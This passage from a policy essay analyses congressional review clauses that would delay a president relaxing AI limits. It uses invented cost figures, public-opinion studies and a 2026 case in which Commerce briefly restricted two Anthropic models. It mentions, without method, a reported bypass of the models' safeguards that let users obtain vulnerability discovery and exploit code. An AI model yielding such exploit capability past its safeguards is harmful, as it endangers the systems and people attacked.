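Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are invented, on a scale where the benefit is 100 and a public defeat subtracts another 50. In the friendly Congress, the president's party controls both chambers and supports him. In the hostile one, majorities in both chambers oppose him but are well short of two thirds.

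| | Friendly Congress | Hostile Congress | Hostile Congress, approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay (D) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of disclosure and votes (V) | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that he is blocked (q) | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Loss if he is blocked (L) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total expected cost | 11.5 | 47.5 | 175 |
| Does he relax the limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a disapproval rule he relaxes the limit in both cases. If the other burdens a hostile Congress places on him stayed the same, he would give up only if the chance of being blocked exceeded 40 percent. On these numbers, the review would still deter him from relaxations he does not much care about, those worth less than about 45 to him under a hostile Congress or about 11 under a friendly one. A favor for one company might be worth less than 45 to him, but a central promise to the AI industry or to China would probably be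 worth more.

The formula overstates the review's effect in two ways. First, V should include only the criticism that the review adds. Trump's waiver of the Graham act's sanctions angered both parties without any review period, and a decision to sell China the best chips would presumably do the same. Second, the president can avoid the review if doing so would hurt him less. If ignoring the law or finding another route would do him only 10 units of harm, a hostile Congress can add at most 10 units to the harm from his decision, whatever the statute provides. The oil license of June 2026 suggests that ignoring a freeze can do a president very little harm.

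Delay may do more harm for AI than it did for sanctions. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* puts a model's product cycle at less than 90 days. A clause with section 216's maximum wait of 82 days could keep a model off the market for most of its useful life. The developer would bear most of the loss, but it would have a strong reason to lobby the president and Congress.

### Whether voters would punish him

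V matters most in the formula because q is usually close to zero. Political scientists have tested something similar to V by asking whether voters think less of a president who acts without Congress.

Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, surveyed about 1,700 American adults. They described three imaginary presidential candidates who wanted, respectively, to legalize medical marijuana, cut corporate taxes and send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others that he would act without Congress. The marijuana candidate lost 12 percentage points of support when he would act alone, and the tax candidate lost 9. The candidate who would send troops lost only 3, a drop that could have been due to chance. Acting alone did not make the candidates look like stronger leaders, and it generally made respondents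 less likely to think the candidates respected the rule of law.

The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. Opponents already disliked him, but supporters could still be disappointed by his methods and may have worried that the next president would undo the policy. If the same holds for AI, a president would risk losing some of the voters who want looser limits. But the penalty was weakest on foreign policy and security, which is where chip controls belong. The candidates in the experiment also had no party, while most voters judge a real president largely by his party.

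In *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, Goehring and Lowande tried to correct some of these weaknesses with a September 2020 study. Their 4,350 respondents each read a text with a photograph about Trump or Obama and one of 15 topics. The president either took a position, worked with Congress on a bill or signed an executive order. Respondents did not punish the president for signing an order, and those who read about an order were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump that November.

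About a week later, the researchers contacted roughly half of the respondents again and told them whether the president had got what he wanted. Approval of his handling of the issue was 6 points lower if he had failed, but success did not raise it. This supports the assumption that L exceeds B, since a president whom Congress blocks has announced a policy and not delivered it. It also means that a president risks little from a review clause that has almost no chance of blocking him.

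The disagreement is partly about what voters object to. In their book, Christenson and Kriner argue that few Americans instinctively object when a president acts alone, but that criticism from Congress and the courts can change their minds. They tested this with five experiments in national surveys in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (2017). In one, all participants read that Obama had ordered limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Some also read that many Democrats in Congress objected, and others that many Republicans did. The objections were that the order would raise energy prices and eliminate jobs, and that such a large change needed a new law.

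Both versions significantly reduced support for the order, and criticism from Republicans lowered it as much as criticism from Obama's own party, according to a summary in the American Journal of Political Science. Congressional criticism also reduced support for Obama's air strikes against the Islamic State and for a cap on student loan payments. If this carries over to AI, a president could not protect public support for his decision just by keeping his own party from criticizing it.

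These experiments give the best support for a review period, because a review period gives critics an occasion to speak and a document to criticize. Without one, most voters may never hear of the decision. The New York Times mentioned only 15 unilateral actions a year from 2001 to 2018, according to a count by Christenson and Kriner that Goehring and Lowande cite. Newspapers would otherwise miss a decision like a change to a technical threshold for chips.

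But the respondents heard Congress's objections without a reply from the president, whereas Obama answered his critics throughout the 2015 review. Also, none of these experiments compares a decision that went through a 30-day review with one that did not. A review might even help the president, because if Congress fails to block him, he can tell voters that he followed the law and that Congress had its chance to object, much as Obama and Reid did.

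Some evidence suggests that presidents respond to public opinion. *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?* (Christenson and Kriner 2019) compared approval ratings with executive orders over time and found that presidents issued more major orders as their approval rose. In a separate article, Kriner and Christenson note that presidents sometimes reverse themselves after objections in Congress, and that those who expect serious political harm may not act at all. But a president can relax an AI limit with a department's rule or a letter to one company, neither of which the study of executive orders would have counted.

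The political scientist Jordan Tama argued in *Forcing the President's Hand* (2020) that Congress often shapes foreign policy through sanctions bills that the executive branch does not want. Congress does this mainly by pushing presidents to act against a foreign government. That is weaker evidence on whether Congress can stop a president from easing the pressure later, as an AI review clause would have to do.

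On this evidence, V is probably small for a routine relaxation and larger for one that becomes a national story. A president late in his second term would care less in both cases, since he cannot run again.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

A case from 2026 shows what a waiting period could do to a restriction on an AI model. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the developer Anthropic by letter that it would need a license before giving any foreign person access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

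According to Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Just Security reported that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, but it had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

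The department relaxed the restriction in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, including organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 it ended the restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

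No law required the administration to notify Congress before it lifted the restriction. The table shows what would have happened if a clause like section 216 had required a 30-day wait.

| Date of notice to Congress | What the department did that day | End of the 30-day wait | Delay compared with July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Imposed the restriction | July 12 | 11 days |
| June 26 | Exempted trusted partners | July 26 | 25 days |
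| June 30 | Ended the restriction | July 30 | 29 days |

The models would realistically have been unavailable until July 30. They could have returned on July 12 at the earliest, if the department had announced its plan to lift the restriction on the day the restriction was imposed. The department could hardly have done that honestly, because it did not yet know whether anyone would fix the problem. If both chambers had passed a resolution of disapproval and Trump had vetoed it, section 216's extra waiting periods could have extended the delay from July 30 to August 21.

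The wait would have had some value if the models were still dangerous. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when the restriction ended, it was unclear what changes or assurances had satisfied officials. A notice with reasons would have told Congress what they were, and specialists could have tested the safeguards before the public got the models back. Instead, members had to ask about the episode at a budget hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported in mid-July that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at the hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction before it was imposed and that the law did not require them to.

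If the restriction was a mistake, a review period would have prolonged it. The June 26 exemption is the clearest example. A model that finds software flaws can also help a power company or a hospital fix them, and those organizations would have waited another month unless the clause had an exception for them.

A mandatory wait would also make the restriction a stronger weapon against a company the president dislikes. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Under a review clause, any restriction would last at least a month, even if officials admitted the next day that they were wrong, and the president could blame Congress for the delay.

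*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress paper by Adam Conner, proposes congressional review of new restrictions on AI rather than of their relaxation. Conner accepts that the June restriction may have been legitimate, but he wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. He worries that a president with secret and undefined powers could favor some companies and punish others.

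A president who expects a review might also avoid issuing a formal restriction, since it would be harder to lift, and rely on informal requests instead. On June 26 OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government never issued an order, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Congress would have no notice of requests like this one and no procedure to review them.

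### When relaxing a limit is the price of a larger one

A clause modeled on section 216 would protect an AI limit from a president who wanted to drop it, but one modeled on INARA, under which Congress reviews agreements, would hinder a president seeking more limits on AI.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train models above a certain level of ability. China would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips. A section 216 clause would delay the chip exports. An INARA clause would cover the whole agreement, including the American promise to limit training, even though that promise tightens a limit. Either clause would put a month of uncertainty between the signing and the first benefits, when opponents could attack the deal.

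This is a problem for supporters of AI restraint, because many of them think one country can't restrain AI alone. The findings in Sanders's data center bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown if other countries joined. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls. But controls that are hard to lift are also hard to trade away in negotiations, as with the Russia sanctions. A permanent ban on chip sales would leave even a careful president with less to offer other countries, though it would also restrain a careless one.

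Lisa Martin, a political scientist, makes the best case for involving Congress anyway. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), she argued that a legislature's participation makes a country's promises more credible. A government that needs its legislature's support learns early which promises it can keep, and other countries can see whether those promises have support at home.

The Iran deal, which Obama saved with the votes of 42 senators and Trump later abandoned, fits this argument fairly well. But INARA did involve Congress, so involvement alone was not enough. A deal can survive review without much support, because opponents need two thirds to block it. Iran would have learned more from a vote of approval. Likewise, China would learn more from 60 senators voting for an AI agreement than from 41 preventing a vote to reject it.

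One difference from the Iran deal makes a review period more useful for an AI agreement. Leaving the Iran deal meant restoring sanctions, which INARA does not review, but leaving an AI agreement would mean relaxing limits on American developers. If Congress had written those limits into law with a clause like section 216, the president would have to notify Congress and wait before relaxing them. The clause would give the other country at least a month's warning and some assurance that the next president could not end the limits in a day.

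Congress could reduce the conflict by setting a stricter rule for concessions than for exchanges. A president who wanted to relax chip controls without getting anything in return would need Congress's approval. If he relaxed them in exchange for verified limits abroad, the change would take effect unless Congress blocked it. Presidents would be tempted to call every relaxation an exchange, so the law would have to define what the other country must do and who verifies it.

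Sanders's data center bill has a simpler mechanism, which would bar exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those it would require in the United States. A country that passed such laws would regain access without a vote in Congress. But the test is unrealistic as written, because the required laws include protection for electricity customers and union jobs at data centers, which have little to do with whether a rival is building dangerous AI.

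### Choosing the terms of an AI clause

The effect of a review period depends most on who must win the vote. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would bar developers from releasing a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations unless they took part in a federal testing program. The bill uses an approval rule for one important decision, which systems are covered. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

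A president would need Congress to change the computing threshold, so he could not quietly exempt most models by raising it. He also could not lower it on his own, which may prove the bigger weakness. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, those systems would not be tested until Congress acted. It would be better to require congressional approval only for changes that exempt systems, and to let officials add systems on their own.

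The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by rule, which would leave fewer developers covered, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower the thresholds and no vote in Congress. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was referred to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Homeland Security Secretary update its definitions every year, also by rule. A review clause in either bill would need to cover these changes, because redefining a limit can relax it as much as repealing it.

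A broad definition of relaxation would also have to include inaction. The Diffusion Rule shows that an administration can make a limit meaningless by announcing that it won't enforce it. INARA's ban on refraining from applying sanctions is a useful model, and it should be easier to apply to a published policy of non-enforcement than to a quiet failure to investigate. Limits that expire need separate treatment. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so a president who disliked it could veto the renewal and let the program expire.

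A long review would not suit emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The Secretary would also have to lift an order as soon as the risk had passed, and a 30-day wait would keep it in force after that point. The bill instead sends each order to Congress and lets the developer challenge it. Congress could require the same prompt report when the Secretary lifts an order, without a waiting period.

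A longer-lasting limit with a review period would need an exception for urgent cases, such as giving a model to hospitals whose systems are under attack. The emergency waiver for arms sales shows the danger of letting the president decide what counts as an emergency. A narrower exception could cover named users for two weeks, with no second exception for the same purpose. It would have allowed some of the access that the Commerce Department granted on June 26 but not the general release four days later.

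The expedited procedure in the arms sales law would be worth copying. It would seldom block a president, but it would raise V by forcing him to veto the resolution himself, and senators in his party could no longer avoid a vote on the resolution by voting against cloture. The clause should also require the president's own signature on the notice, so that his allies could not present a disapproval as an attack on career officials, as McConnell did over Rusal.

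None of this helps if the president ignores the law, as the Iran freeze showed in 2026. A right to sue would give a court a chance to stop him, but the AI bills give that right only to companies that object to restrictions. A developer could challenge a FRONTIER Act order in the federal district court in Washington, and a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act in the appeals court there. Neither the summary nor the bill's text gives anyone a right to challenge a decision to relax a limit.

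The constitutional rules on standing make that gap hard to close. A company that loses access to a model has an obvious injury, as Legion LegalTech did. A person who fears that a newly released model will help someone attack a hospital has a harder case, because the harm is uncertain and shared with everyone else. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't waive the requirement of a concrete injury. The threat of a lawsuit may still affect opinion somewhat. Christenson and Kriner's *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism* argues that courts can restrain presidents informally, though it acknowledges the conventional view that legal challenges are rare and successful ones rarer.

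It would be more reliable for the limit to bind developers directly, so that releasing a model during the review period was illegal. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce some of its penalties, and a review clause could give them the same role. They would have to prove only that a developer had broken the law, not that the president's decision had injured them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that released a covered model without taking part in the testing program would owe at least $1 million a day. A court might hesitate to fine a company that had relied on the president's permission, but the company would still have to consider that the next administration, or a state, might try to collect.
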